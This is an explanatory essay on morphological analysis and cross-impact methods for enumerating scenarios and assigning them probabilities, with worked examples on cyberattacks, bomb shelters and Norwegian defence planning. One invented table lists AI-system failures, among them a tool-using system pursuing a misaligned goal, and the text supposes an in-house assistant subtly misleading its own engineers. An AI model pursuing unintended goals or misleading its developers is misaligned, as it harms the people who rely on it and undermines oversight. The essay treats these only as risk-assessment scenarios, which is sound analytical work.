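# Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods for enumerating scenario combinations

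## What does it mean to enumerate scenarios instead of brainstorming them?

Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods are techniques for building scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future could turn out. Engineers and planners have used them since the middle of the twentieth century on subjects as different as jet engines, bomb shelters and the softwood lumber trade, and some researchers now apply the same approach to the risks of advanced AI. An analyst starts with a table of the factors that matter and the states each could take, rather than with a story. She then combines the states mechanically, so each combination is included whether or not anyone had thought of it.

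The usual alternative is free-form brainstorming, in which people who know the subject meet and say what could happen. This is quick, needs little preparation beyond inviting the right people, and doesn't confine participants to categories fixed in advance. Someone who has seen a strange accident can describe it, including the order in which things went wrong. Safety engineers have also given brainstorming some structure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the Structured What-If Technique, in which guidewords such as "timing" and "amount" prompt a group's "what if" questions. A list of guidewords is something like a list of factors, so the line between brainstorming and enumeration is not sharp.

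Brainstorming is weak because it relies on what comes to mind. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used the term "availability" for judging how common or plausible something is by how easily we think of examples. They thought this habit was efficient and usually effective, but prone to predictable errors. In one of their experiments, subjects estimated how many different committees could be formed from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct number is 45 for both, because every choice of eight members leaves out a different pair. Small committees are easier to picture, so there seemed to be more of them. The subjects were estimating a number, not listing scenarios, so the result gives us reason to distrust brainstormed lists but doesn't measure how much they miss.

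### Factors, values and configurations

A factor is one dimension along which scenarios differ. A value is one of the alternative states that a factor can take. A configuration is a combination with exactly one value from every factor. Other authors write "parameter" or "descriptor" for factor and "condition" or "state" for value. The table of all the factors and their values is a morphological field, or Zwicky box. Here is an invented one for cyberattacks:

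| Actor | Target | Way in |
|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Hospital | Deceptive email |
| Organised gang | Bank | Tampered software update |
| State agency | Power grid | Bribed insider |

Each of the three actors can go with each of the three targets, which makes nine pairs, and each pair can go with any of the three ways in, which makes 27 configurations. In general, if there are n factors and the first has v₁ values, the second v₂ and so on, the number of configurations is the product

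N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.

Five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 configurations, which one person could read through in a day. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, which would take about 81 years of full-time work at one minute each. Real studies reach such sizes quickly. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes a Swedish study of what to do with the national bomb-shelter programme after the Cold War. The study's ten factors gave more than 500,000 configurations, and a six-factor version for teaching has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,304.

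A configuration is only the outline of a scenario. "Organised gang, power grid, bribed insider" doesn't give a sequence of events, so somebody has to work out how the gang found the insider and what happened to the grid. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, treats a configuration as a scenario, which is harmless shorthand if one remembers that many different stories fit each configuration.

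### Where the methods come from

Fritz Zwicky, after whom the box is named, was a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. Ritchey (1998) reports in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* that he used and promoted his "morphological approach" in almost all of his work from 1940 onwards. In his Halley lecture at Oxford, Zwicky (1948) described the aim as seeing all the possible solutions to a large problem. He thought the approach was first used fully consciously during the war, when not even the richest nation could afford to experiment in every direction at once, and he pointed to the jet engines that resulted. Zwicky was looking for things to build, which requires only one good configuration, whereas a risk analyst using the method has to worry about the configurations she ignores.

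Cross-impact analysis grew out of forecasting. In the 1960s, forecasters had the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives anonymous estimates and revises them after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The method did not analyze how one event would affect another, and in 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer set out to add this. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they first applied the idea in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to promote its hundredth anniversary. Each card showed a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to settle whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how far to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. By the end, the players had sorted the cards into events that had happened and events that had not, which together formed a scenario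 that nobody had written in advance.

Each card in that game is a factor with two values, "happens" and "does not happen", so the product rule applies too. According to Gordon, most cross-impact studies include between 10 and 40 events. Ten events give 1,024 configurations, and forty give about 1.1 trillion.

### What an unlisted scenario does to a risk estimate

Gaps in a list of scenarios matter a great deal once somebody wants to add up the risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario sᵢ gets a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

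R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

A common way to summarize a list of scenarios is the expected damage, which is the sum of each scenario's probability times its damage (pᵢ × xᵢ). Kaplan and Garrick think a single number is too poor a summary and prefer a curve that shows the probability of damage at or above each level. Both methods leave out any scenario that nobody listed. Suppose the listed scenarios come to $2 million of expected damage a year, and an unlisted one has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of doing $5 billion of damage. Including it would add $5 million and raise the estimate to $7 million.

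For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same worry from a workshop of 22 experts. If the chosen scenarios capture only a fraction of the risk, the totals may be systematically too low, and many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. The paper also notes the lack of objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Calling the result a lower bound assumes that the analyst estimates each scenario on its own and does not overestimate it. If she instead makes the probabilities of the listed scenarios sum to one, she assigns them the probability that belongs to the unlisted ones, and the total can be too high or too low.

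Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants. The critics argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the worrying scenarios are the ones "you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" to the table and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. Adding "other" makes the list logically complete and forces the analyst to estimate the probability of the scenarios she left out. But the category needs a damage estimate too, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for events nobody has described. It also gives an engineer nothing specific to guard against.

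Judging by what they publish, AI companies have done little to list risks by any method. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), nine of twelve companies monitored between two and four risk domains, mostly without explaining the choice, and almost all scored zero on identifying new ones. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically enumerate the ways people could misuse their systems. Some researchers want assessors to enumerate systematically. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends going through every category of a system's operating conditions and considering the hazards that arise when they interact, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) crosses actors, targets and attack vectors to get 560 combinations.

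### Three kinds of gap

A list of scenarios can be incomplete because it lacks a combination, a value or a factor. Crossing the values of the listed factors helps only with missing combinations.

Suppose a group brainstorms about cyberattacks and comes up with three scenarios. A gang gets into a hospital with a deceptive email, a state agency reaches the power grid through a tampered software update, and a lone criminal bribes an insider at a bank. Together these scenarios use every value in the table above, but they cover only three of the 27 possible configurations. One missing combination is a gang that bribes an insider at the power grid, even though the group mentioned gangs, insiders and power grids separately. Crossing the values fills such gaps in principle, because the resulting field contains every combination. In practice, somebody still has to pick this combination out of the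 field, which is easy with 27 configurations and very hard with ten million.

Now suppose the list of actors should have included an AI agent acting without any human direction. Adding this missing value raises the number of configurations from 27 to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Crossing the original values could not have produced any of the nine additional configurations.

A missing factor is harder to notice. The table has no entry for how long the intruder goes undetected. If the analyst adds that factor with the values "hours", "weeks" and "months", the 27 configurations become 81. Each of the original 27 covered three quite different attacks, and people who rated its severity probably had one of the three in mind without saying which. Gordon gives the same warning about cross-impact studies, which completely exclude any influence that the analysts leave out of the set of events.

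Zwicky's own career shows that even a determined lister of possibilities can overlook important ones. In 1940 he took several inventions to Britain to help against the German air force. His favourite was explosive mines that hung in the air on long wires. Dyson (2020), in *The Power of Morphological Thinking*, remarks that Zwicky never imagined the two inventions that did give Britain a military advantage, microwave radar and computer-aided code-breaking. Dyson does not describe any table that Zwicky drew up for air defence, so the story is evidence about the man more than about the method. Still, someone has to think of an entry such as radar before it can be combined with others.

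Ritchey is more hopeful. He argues that vague definitions and incomplete ranges of values come to light at once when a group starts comparing values in pairs. That seems plausible for definitions, since people who disagree about whether a state agency would bribe an insider may discover that they never settled who counts as an insider. But a participant still has to notice the gap and fill it, and Ritchey reports no test of how often this happens. Ziosi and colleagues also pass on a warning that taxonomies of risk may convey a misleading sense of completeness. A table of 243 configurations covers every combination of five factors with three values each, but it may leave out other relevant factors or values.

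### Three questions about a pair of values

Ten factors with five values each give about ten million configurations, which is too many for anyone to judge one by one. A group can judge pairs of values instead, because there are only 1,125 of them: 45 pairs of factors, with 25 pairs of values for each. The main methods therefore start from judgements about pairs, but they differ in what the experts have to judge.

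One question to ask about two values is whether they can coexist. In a country that depends on rain, "three years of severe drought" and "full reservoirs" presumably cannot. This is a question of consistency. Ritchey stresses that it involves no reference to causality or direction, so the answer is the same whichever value comes first. In the shelter study, giving everybody the same quality of shelter was incompatible with any form of geographical priority, so every configuration that contained both was inconsistent. Modern morphological analysis rests on judgements of this kind.

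Experts can also judge whether one value promotes or hinders another. Drought promotes power shortages where the electricity comes from dams, but a power shortage does not promote drought. Because influence can differ by direction, the 1,125 pairs need 2,250 judgments, each expressed as a degree. Cross-impact balance analysis, a method that dates from 2006, is built on these judgments. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the analyst's task as quantifying how far each state promotes or inhibits every other. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method's software, describes the results as a network of influences. The analyst then searches that network for internally consistent scenarios.

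The original cross-impact method depends on the probability that two events happen together. Gordon phrases the question as "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" An expert who had given event n a probability of 0.50 might raise it to 0.75 on learning that m had happened. Multiplying 0.75 by the probability of m gives the probability that both happen.

Whether two events are consistent, how strongly one influences the other, and how likely they are to occur together are separate questions. If a severe drought has a 10% chance in a given year, and a power shortage follows 60% of the time, the two are consistent and the influence is strong, but the chance of both is only 6%. Drought and heavy use of air conditioning may often coincide because hot summers bring both, though neither does much to cause the other. An expert who gives that pair a high influence score because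 they coincide has mistaken correlation for influence.

Methods that share the name "cross-impact" can require different judgments from experts. Panula-Ontto compared eight cross-impact approaches and found that three use conditional probabilities as input, three use indices of influence, and two use rules for adjusting probabilities. He sees a trade-off between accuracy and ease. Explicit probabilities allow richer results, such as tests of what a policy would change, but experts have to supply more numbers.

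## How does morphological analysis build a field of combinations and remove the impossible ones?

Zwicky's procedure had five steps, which Ritchey quotes from Zwicky's main book on the subject. The analyst states the problem concisely, finds every factor that might matter to its solution, builds the box, examines all the solutions in it, and puts the best ones into practice. Most of the work is in the fourth step. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces a box for engines that Zwicky published in 1962. It has six factors and 576 configurations, few enough for a patient engineer to check one at a time. For larger tables, Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland, who both worked on scenarios of the future, had independently found a short cut by the 1980s, which was to judge pairs and delete every configuration that contains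 a rejected pair. Ritchey calls this cross-consistency assessment.

### From a question to a table

The first three steps are harder than they look. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, by Johansen, describes how a small group of experts carried them out for the Norwegian Chief of Defence, who needed scenarios for a defence study in 2007. Before the group could answer what security challenges Norway would face, they had to define Norway (its territory, people and state institutions) and a challenge (mostly something that comes from outside). They then found their factors by asking who could threaten the country, what such an actor would want, what method it would use and what means that method would require.

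Johansen says that a factor's values must cover every form the factor can take and should overlap as little as possible. His group started from the extremes and worked inwards. For actors, the extremes were a state, the most powerful kind, and a single individual, the least powerful. Between them the group settled for "network" and "business enterprise", though Johansen admits that the number of possible intermediate values is unlimited. The list of means ends with "other means", which makes it exhaustive by definition. But this entry has the same weakness as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, since nobody can tell what is in it.

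Overlap matters because a configuration takes exactly one value from each factor. If two values can both hold at once, the table has no place for cases where they do. Ritchey allows lists of compatible values as long as the analyst defines them as such, and they suit factors where several values often hold together, such as an organisation's goals. Each entry is then a yes-or-no factor of its own, so a list of six entries has 64 possible states, of which the usual product rule counts only six.

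The Norwegian table had 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values. After the group judged the pairs, 12 configurations remained, and Johansen sorted them into six classes, including "strategic attack", "coercive diplomacy" and "criminality".

### Eighteen ways for an AI system to fail

A smaller box makes it possible to follow every deletion. This invented one is about failures of an AI system:

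| Deployment | Autonomy | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Answers questions | Outside malicious user |
| Closed interface | Acts with tools | Misaligned goal |
| Open weights | | Operator error |

"Internal use only" means that only the developer's staff can use the system. With a closed interface, outsiders send requests to the developer's computers, while with open weights, anyone can download the system and run it. A system that acts with tools can run programs or send email, whereas one that doesn't only writes replies. A misaligned goal is one that the system pursues but its developers did not intend. Real accidents often have several causes, so the last column must refer to the main source of the failure to keep its values from overlapping.

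There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 configurations. There are 21 pairs of values, with 3 × 2 = 6 for deployment and autonomy, 3 × 3 = 9 for deployment and source of failure, and 2 × 3 = 6 for autonomy and source of failure.

The six pairs of deployment and autonomy are all possible, because a developer can release either kind of system in any of the three ways. Among the nine pairs of deployment and source, "internal use only" cannot go with "outside malicious user", because only staff can reach the system. Rejecting that pair removes two configurations, one for each level of autonomy. Suppose the group also rejects "answers questions" with "misaligned goal", reasoning that a system that can't act can't pursue a goal. That removes three more, one for each kind of deployment. No configuration contains both rejected pairs, since each configuration has only one source of failure, so 18 − 2 − 3 = 13 remain.

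| | Internal use only | Closed interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, outside malicious user | deleted (first pair) | kept | kept |
| Answers questions, misaligned goal | deleted (second pair) | deleted (second pair) | deleted (second pair) |
| Answers questions, operator error | kept | kept | kept |
| Acts with tools, outside malicious user | deleted (first pair) | kept | kept |
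| Acts with tools, misaligned goal | kept | kept | kept |
| Acts with tools, operator error | kept | kept | kept |

The first rejection follows from what the words mean, but the second rests on a doubtful claim about the world. A system that only answers questions can still mislead the person who reads the answer, and an engineer who copies a program out of a reply and runs it acts on the system's behalf. If a group accepts this objection, it keeps the pair, and 16 configurations survive instead of 13.

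After the deletions, the analyst can fix some values and see which others remain possible. Ritchey does this with the Swedish bomb shelters. He fixes the policy that everybody gets the same quality of shelter, and the software marks the values of the other five factors that are still open. Any factor can serve as the starting point. In the AI box, fixing "internal use only" and "answers questions" leaves "operator error" as the only source of failure. The group never judged this claim about a whole class of systems. It follows from the two rejections together, one of which was doubtful. A developer who relied on it would have no scenario in which an in-house assistant gives its own engineers subtly bad advice.

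The display can also suggest more configurations than survive. If the analyst fixes "closed interface", both levels of autonomy and all three sources of failure remain open, which suggests six configurations. Only five survive, because "answers questions" and "misaligned goal" are each possible with a closed interface but not with each other. The display shows this conflict only after she fixes one of those two values.

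### Why a few hundred judgements can empty a large field

If factor i has nᵢ values, the number of pairs to judge is the sum of nᵢ × nⱼ over all pairs of factors. With n factors of v values each, this comes to

v² × n(n − 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the number of factors, while the number of configurations, vⁿ, grows exponentially. Adding an eleventh factor to a table of ten factors with five values each would raise the judgements from 1,125 to 1,375, but it would multiply the 9.77 million configurations by five.

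Each rejected pair rules out 1/(nᵢ × nⱼ) of the original field. In the AI box, the first pair ruled out one ninth of the 18 configurations and the second ruled out one sixth. In the ten-factor field the fraction is one twenty-fifth, so the first rejection deletes 390,625 configurations. Later rejections usually delete fewer, because earlier ones have already removed some of the same configurations.

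Even so, the field shrinks very fast. A configuration of ten factors contains 45 pairs and survives only if none of them is rejected. If a group rejected a tenth of the pairs at random, about 0.9⁴⁵, or just under 1%, of configurations would survive. Actual groups get results of the same order. Ritchey (2011), in *Wicked Problems*, tabulates 16 models from his own practice, each with four to ten factors. The groups rejected 9% to 31% of the pairs, which left 0.6% to 6% of the configurations.

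These reductions, which practitioners like to report, do not show that the judgements were good, because rejecting pairs at random could shrink the field just as much. The remaining list can also be too long to read. One percent of the ten-factor field is still nearly 100,000 configurations, so the analyst needs another way to select among them.

The number of pairs also limits how large a table a group can handle. Ritchey recommends six or seven participants and never more than eight, because in larger groups people stop talking to one another and start addressing the room. Developing a model usually takes two to six days of workshops, though some of his studies took up to 20 days over 18 months. For a two-day workshop, he puts the limit at about 100,000 configurations. Seven factors of five values give 78,125 configurations and 525 pairs. At one minute a pair, checking them would take almost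 nine hours, which supports his limit because the group will already have spent at least a day building the table. He thinks even five or six factors are hard to manage without software.

### Three grounds for rejecting a pair

Because the deletion is fast, it is important to know why a group rejected each pair. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for rejection.

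A logical rejection rests only on what the concepts mean. For example, "internal use only" contradicts "outside malicious user" if the first phrase describes who can reach the system. If it describes the developer's policy, the pair is possible, because a thief with a stolen password is an outside malicious user of an internal system. Even a logical rejection therefore depends on the definitions that the group has written down. Ritchey warns that some modellers see a contradiction between two factors as a flaw in the table and want to redesign the factors until it disappears. He gives the counterexample of the clash between equal shelter and geographical priority in the Swedish study. One factor came from a study of economic and technical feasibility and the other from a government policy programme, so the contradiction revealed a conflict in Swedish policy that redesigning the factors would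 have hidden. He adds that logical contradictions usually account for only a small part of the rejections. Most rejections therefore rest on somebody's view of how the world works or how it ought to be.

Empirical rejections are based on how the world works. Ritchey's example, from a study of disaster planning in Kobe, is the pair "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard from occurring". Builders can reduce the damage from an earthquake, but nobody can stop one. He adds "yet", because such judgements depend on current knowledge and technology. This is a serious difficulty for scenarios, which describe the future. Ritchey concedes in *Wicked Problems* that tables of scenarios are often hard to reduce for this reason, since a combination that seems improbable now may well hold in five, ten or fifty years. In a Swedish study of how to make manufacturers responsible for their products as waste, the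 group judged pairs to cut a table of strategies, which the responsible organisations could largely control, from 34,560 configurations to 480. The study did not rely on such a reduction for its table of outside developments, which had 20,736 configurations. Instead, the analysts picked out eight to work with.

The Norwegian study shows how much of the field one empirical judgement can remove. The group rejected the pair of "state" with "military control over entire territory". Johansen explains that Russia was the only state with a possible motive, and that the group thought it lacked the capacity, given how long a build-up would take and what Norway and NATO could do in the meantime. That pair occurs in only 24 of the 768 configurations. But no other actor in the table could occupy the country either, and the group held that overthrowing the Norwegian government would require occupying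 all of it. Rejecting the pair therefore also eliminated all 192 configurations with the goal of "regime change", a quarter of the field.

Both steps are open to challenge. An invader might bring down a government by seizing little more than the capital, and estimates of another country's military capacity can go out of date. Johansen writes that a scenario belongs in the set because it might happen, however improbable it is, and that wars are rare and extreme events which defence planners exist to consider. Yet his test of empirical consistency excludes whatever is "highly improbable". These two standards seem incompatible within the same table, and here the stricter one removed the worst outcome on the list. Johansen recommends changing the contested judgements to see how the result changes, which seems the minimum an analyst should do.

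Normative rejections are based on what people find acceptable. Ritchey divides them into practical and ethical ones. When Swedish fire chiefs assessed how well rescue services were prepared for chemical accidents, they rejected the combination of specialised equipment and inadequate training because it was a bad use of expensive resources, though they considered it fully possible. An ethical case came up in workshops for an Asian ministry of education, where the group had to ask for which purposes, if any, it would be right for schools to assess pupils' moral values. Ritchey wants groups to settle what is possible before they discuss what is desirable, and to label normative rejections clearly. Otherwise people may mistake ideology for evidence, or present a legitimate ethical objection as a technical one.

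Deleting unacceptable options makes sense when choosing a policy, but it is a mistake when listing risks, because unacceptable things happen. Ritchey reports that the combination the fire chiefs rejected, and similar issues, had caused problems in the past. A risk analyst who copied their table would therefore have deleted a scenario of a kind already known to cause trouble. In the AI box, a group might similarly reject "open weights" with "acts with tools" because releasing such a system would be irresponsible. That would reduce the 13 configurations to 10 by removing the three in which someone releases such a system anyway.

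A group can use more marks than "possible" and "impossible". Zwicky and Rhyne, who worked by hand, used only those two, but Ritchey's groups normally add a third for pairs that are possible but unlikely or debatable. They can also flag a pair, for example as a "wild card" if a new technology might make it possible. Ritchey advises against many more grades, because a fine scale implies knowledge that the participants don't have. The middle mark clearly suits the pair "answers questions" and "misaligned goal". It lets the analyst look at the field with and without the doubtful configurations, which she couldn't do if they had been removed as impossible.

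### How careful groups still delete too much

Participants acting in good faith sometimes rule out possible configurations, often because they reason through a third factor without noticing. For example, in a country that gets its electricity from dams, the reservoirs might be full, half full or empty. A long drought rules out full reservoirs, and empty reservoirs rule out plentiful electricity. A participant thinking of the reservoirs may then also reject the pair "drought" and "plentiful electricity". But this deletes a possible configuration, in which the drought leaves the reservoirs half full, with enough water to run the turbines.

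Ritchey regards this as the typical error of beginners, who look for incompatibilities between every two factors. He recommends first asking whether the two factors are directly connected. If they are not, the group leaves the whole block of pairs blank, which also saves time. In the AI box, deployment and autonomy have no direct connection, so asking this one question lets the group skip six of the 21 judgements.

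A missing value can also cause possible configurations to be removed. Suppose someone adds a fourth factor to the AI box, "kind of tool", with the values "web browser", "email" and "laboratory equipment". A system that only answers questions is incompatible with all three. Since every configuration needs a value from every factor, all the configurations with "answers questions" would be removed, including those in which an outsider uses the answers to do harm. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring the group to add an entry such as "none of the above" or "not relevant" to any factor in which a value has no compatible partner. The rule doesn't detect a missing value if every listed value still has a compatible partner in each of the other factors, and it doesn't detect a missing factor.

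Ritchey also insists that groups write down their reasons during the session, because they soon forget them. He expects clients to ask why a rejected pair is impossible and to ask for an example of a pair that the group left open. The first question matters more for a risk analyst, because wrongly rejecting a pair removes a possible scenario that can then be found only by going back to the record of rejections. If a pair is wrongly left open, someone will waste time on an impossible scenario but will probably notice the mistake.

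### When no two values clash but three do

Judging pairs, however carefully, cannot rule out a configuration whose values are compatible two at a time but not all together. Suppose an AI developer has ten engineers to spare for safety work. It could use them to test the system for weaknesses before release, to monitor it in use, or to respond to incidents, and each job takes four people. If each job is a factor with the values "yes" and "no", there are eight configurations and twelve pairs of values. Every pair is possible, because any two jobs take only eight engineers. But the configuration with all three jobs needs twelve engineers, so it is impossible even though it passes every pairwise check.

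The group cannot fix this by rejecting a pair. If it rejects the pair of testing and monitoring, it removes the impossible configuration but also a feasible one, in which the developer tests and monitors but has no incident team. The same problem arises with the other two pairs.

In *Wicked Problems* Ritchey calls this "cumulative inconsistency" and gives rising costs spread over several factors as an example. More generally, he notes that whether two values are compatible often depends on a third. He thinks this causes no problem in many cases, and his rule is that a pair must stay if it is possible under some circumstances. That rule is right for anyone worried about missing a scenario, because its errors leave impossible configurations in the field rather than remove possible ones. By the same rule, the group should keep the disputed pair in the AI box if there is even one kind of deployment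 in which a system that only answers questions could do harm through a misaligned goal.

Judging every set of three values would catch the engineers' case, but ten factors with five values each would then need 15,000 judgements instead of 1,125, because there are 120 sets of three factors with 125 combinations each. Ritchey's software instead lets groups add judgements on three or more values where they see a need. If such judgements become a dominant feature of a model, he suggests turning the table into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each factor has a list of probabilities for its values, given the values of the factors that influence it. If two factors influence a third, the third factor's list covers every combination of the three, and the analyst can give an impossible one a probability of zero. She then has to supply causal directions and probabilities, which she did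 not need for judging consistency. Ritchey found that groups who faced all of this from the start were daunted, and he prefers to build the morphological table first.

The remaining option is to choose some configurations and check each one as a whole. Ritchey recommends this for tables of scenarios that are risky to prune, and mentions it for fields well above 100,000 configurations. Someone who reads all the values of a configuration together can notice that the engineers don't add up, but only in the configurations that were chosen. In the Swedish waste study, the eight chosen scenarios together used every value in the table, and the other 20,728 configurations were left aside.

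## How can judgements about pairs of events give probabilities to whole scenarios?

A morphological field can show which configurations are possible, but not how likely any of them is. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first scenario planners at Shell and elsewhere were adamant that nobody should ever give scenarios probabilities. But a risk analyst who uses Kaplan and Garrick's triplets needs probabilities, because each triplet includes one. She can't ask experts for ten million of them. In probabilistic cross-impact methods, experts therefore judge single events and pairs of events, and the analyst calculates the probabilities of whole scenarios from those judgements.

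### Deciding the events one at a time

Gordon and Helmer's method gives each event an initial probability. The experts then fill in a cross-impact matrix, in which each cell gives the new probability of one event if another happens. Gordon warns that they are likely to fall asleep before finishing the matrix, which needs 90 judgements for ten events and 1,560 for forty.

One of his examples is about the chemical industry. Increased government intervention in innovation has a probability of 0.20, and so do declining returns on conventional research. If the intervention happens, the probability of declining returns rises to 0.40. The computer converts these probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), which rise from 0.25 to 0.67, so intervention multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Working with odds keeps a probability below 1 even when several events push it up. A second ratio applies if there is no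 intervention. The experts don't have to supply it, because the initial 0.20 must be the weighted average of the two cases:

0.20 = 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × x, which gives x = 0.15.

The computer now picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens. The computer then adjusts the odds of the other events and repeats the process with those that remain until none are left, which produces one configuration. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened is its adjusted probability, and the share that ended in a particular configuration estimates that configuration's probability.

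The meaning of the adjusted probabilities depends on how the experts made their initial estimates. If they judged each event in isolation, the runs add the influence of the other events. If they had already allowed for the other events, the adjusted probabilities should be close to the initial ones, and a large difference suggests that some judgements were inconsistent.

An analyst can also test a policy by setting an event's probability to 1 and running the matrix again. When Gordon does this with government intervention, the probability of declining research returns rises from 0.20 to only 0.29, although the matrix gives 0.40 if intervention happens. The random order of events probably explains the difference. In about half the runs, the computer determines whether returns decline while the probability is still near 0.20, and the later intervention can't change the result, so the average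 over all runs should be about 0.30. The other seven results in Gordon's two tests are also close to halfway between the initial probability and the one in the matrix. An expert who meant 0.40 as the probability of declining returns in a world with intervention would therefore see only about half of the effect she described. One remedy is to fix the order of events where it is known, and Panula-Ontto's method, AXIOM, gives every factor a position in time.

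Random runs also estimate the probability of a rare configuration poorly. A configuration with a one-in-a-million chance turns up about once in a million runs. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, point out that unlikely scenarios appear in very few runs although their consequences may be severe.

### Numbers that no joint distribution fits

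A joint distribution gives every configuration a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The experts' numbers are coherent if at least one joint distribution matches all of them. The numbers in early matrices were often incoherent.

Gordon offers a partial check. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has 0.60. In 100 imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. In general,

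(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m),

where 0 and 1 replace any limit that falls outside them. An expert who answers zero has contradicted her own initial probabilities and must change something.

Numbers can pass this check and still be incoherent, as in a matrix Gordon uses to demonstrate the odds calculation. Event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has 0.40. If event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60, and if event 1 happens, the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50. Both answers are within the limits. But the first implies that the two events happen together with a probability of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the second implies 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so no joint distribution can fit both.

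The chemical example suggests why careful people give such answers. A sixfold growth in the use of plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, because more plastic leads to more demand for consumer protection. Intervention lowers the probability of that growth from 0.15 to 0.10. Both judgements are sensible if they describe each event's effect on the other. But they cannot both hold as conditional probabilities, because if plastics growth makes intervention more likely, learning of intervention must make plastics growth more likely by the same proportion. An expert who fills in the matrix this way has judged how the events influence each other, while the calculation requires the probability that they occur together.

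In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out requirements for an admissible set of probabilities and expressed misgivings about then-current practice. They also derived bounds on the probability that several events happen together. These bounds could replace the random runs.

Even checking each pair in both directions can miss inconsistencies among three or more events. Suppose an expert gives each of three firms a 40% chance of winning a contract that only one firm can win. Any two firms pass the check because their chances add up to 80%, but the chances of all three add up to 120%, which is impossible.

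SMIC, a 1970s method associated with the French forecaster Michel Godet, corrects incoherent answers. Experts give the initial probability of each event, and its probability when each other event does or does not happen. A computer then looks for coherent numbers as close as possible to these answers. It calculates a probability for each of the 2ⁿ configurations of n events and ranks them, so six events give a ranked list of 64. Godet recommends studying the most probable ones in more detail. That is reasonable for a company's strategy but risky for a safety analyst, who may care most about an improbable scenario.

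According to Panula-Ontto, Godet and his colleagues concede that several solutions exist and that the choice among them is somewhat arbitrary. A better program could not remove this problem entirely, because even coherent judgements about pairs usually don't determine the probabilities of whole scenarios. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and any two happen together with a probability of 0.25. If the events are independent, like three tosses of a fair coin, the probability of all three is 0.125. If the third event happens when exactly one of the first two does, and not otherwise, all three can never happen together. If it instead happens when both or neither of the first two do, the probability of all three is 0.25. The probabilities of the single events and pairs are the same in every case. For ten events, the analyst needs 1,023 numbers to fix the joint distribution,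 while judgements about single events and pairs supply at most 55.

### One ratio for each pair

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, calculate the highest and lowest risk that the experts' judgements allow, rather than a single value. Part of their motive is that an analyst who studies only a few selected scenarios may underestimate the total risk. They also object that cross-impact balance analysis can leave too few scenarios, or none.

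They measure the relation between two values from different factors by

C = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

C equals P(A given B) / P(A), or how many times as likely A becomes once we know that B has happened. It is 1 if the two events are independent and 0 if they never happen together. Exchanging A and B doesn't change C, so the contradiction in Gordon's demonstration matrix can't arise. This symmetry also halves the number of judgements needed.

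C contains no information about causes. Roponen and Salo, who use the same ratio, note that it can be high when two values share a cause, even if neither causes the other. An expert used to thinking in causes may forget this when she answers.

Suppose that a flood has a 0.3 chance of closing the only road to a town in the next ten years (A), and that the town's power supply has a 0.4 chance of failing in the same period (B). If these are independent, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability of both can't exceed 0.3, the probability of A alone, so C, the ratio of the joint probability to its value under independence, can't exceed 0.3/0.12 = 2.5. An engineer who knows that the power station is near the river might put C between 1.5 and 2, which gives a joint probability between 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18 and 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. A conservative analyst who worries about a hospital losing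 both power and road access uses 0.24.

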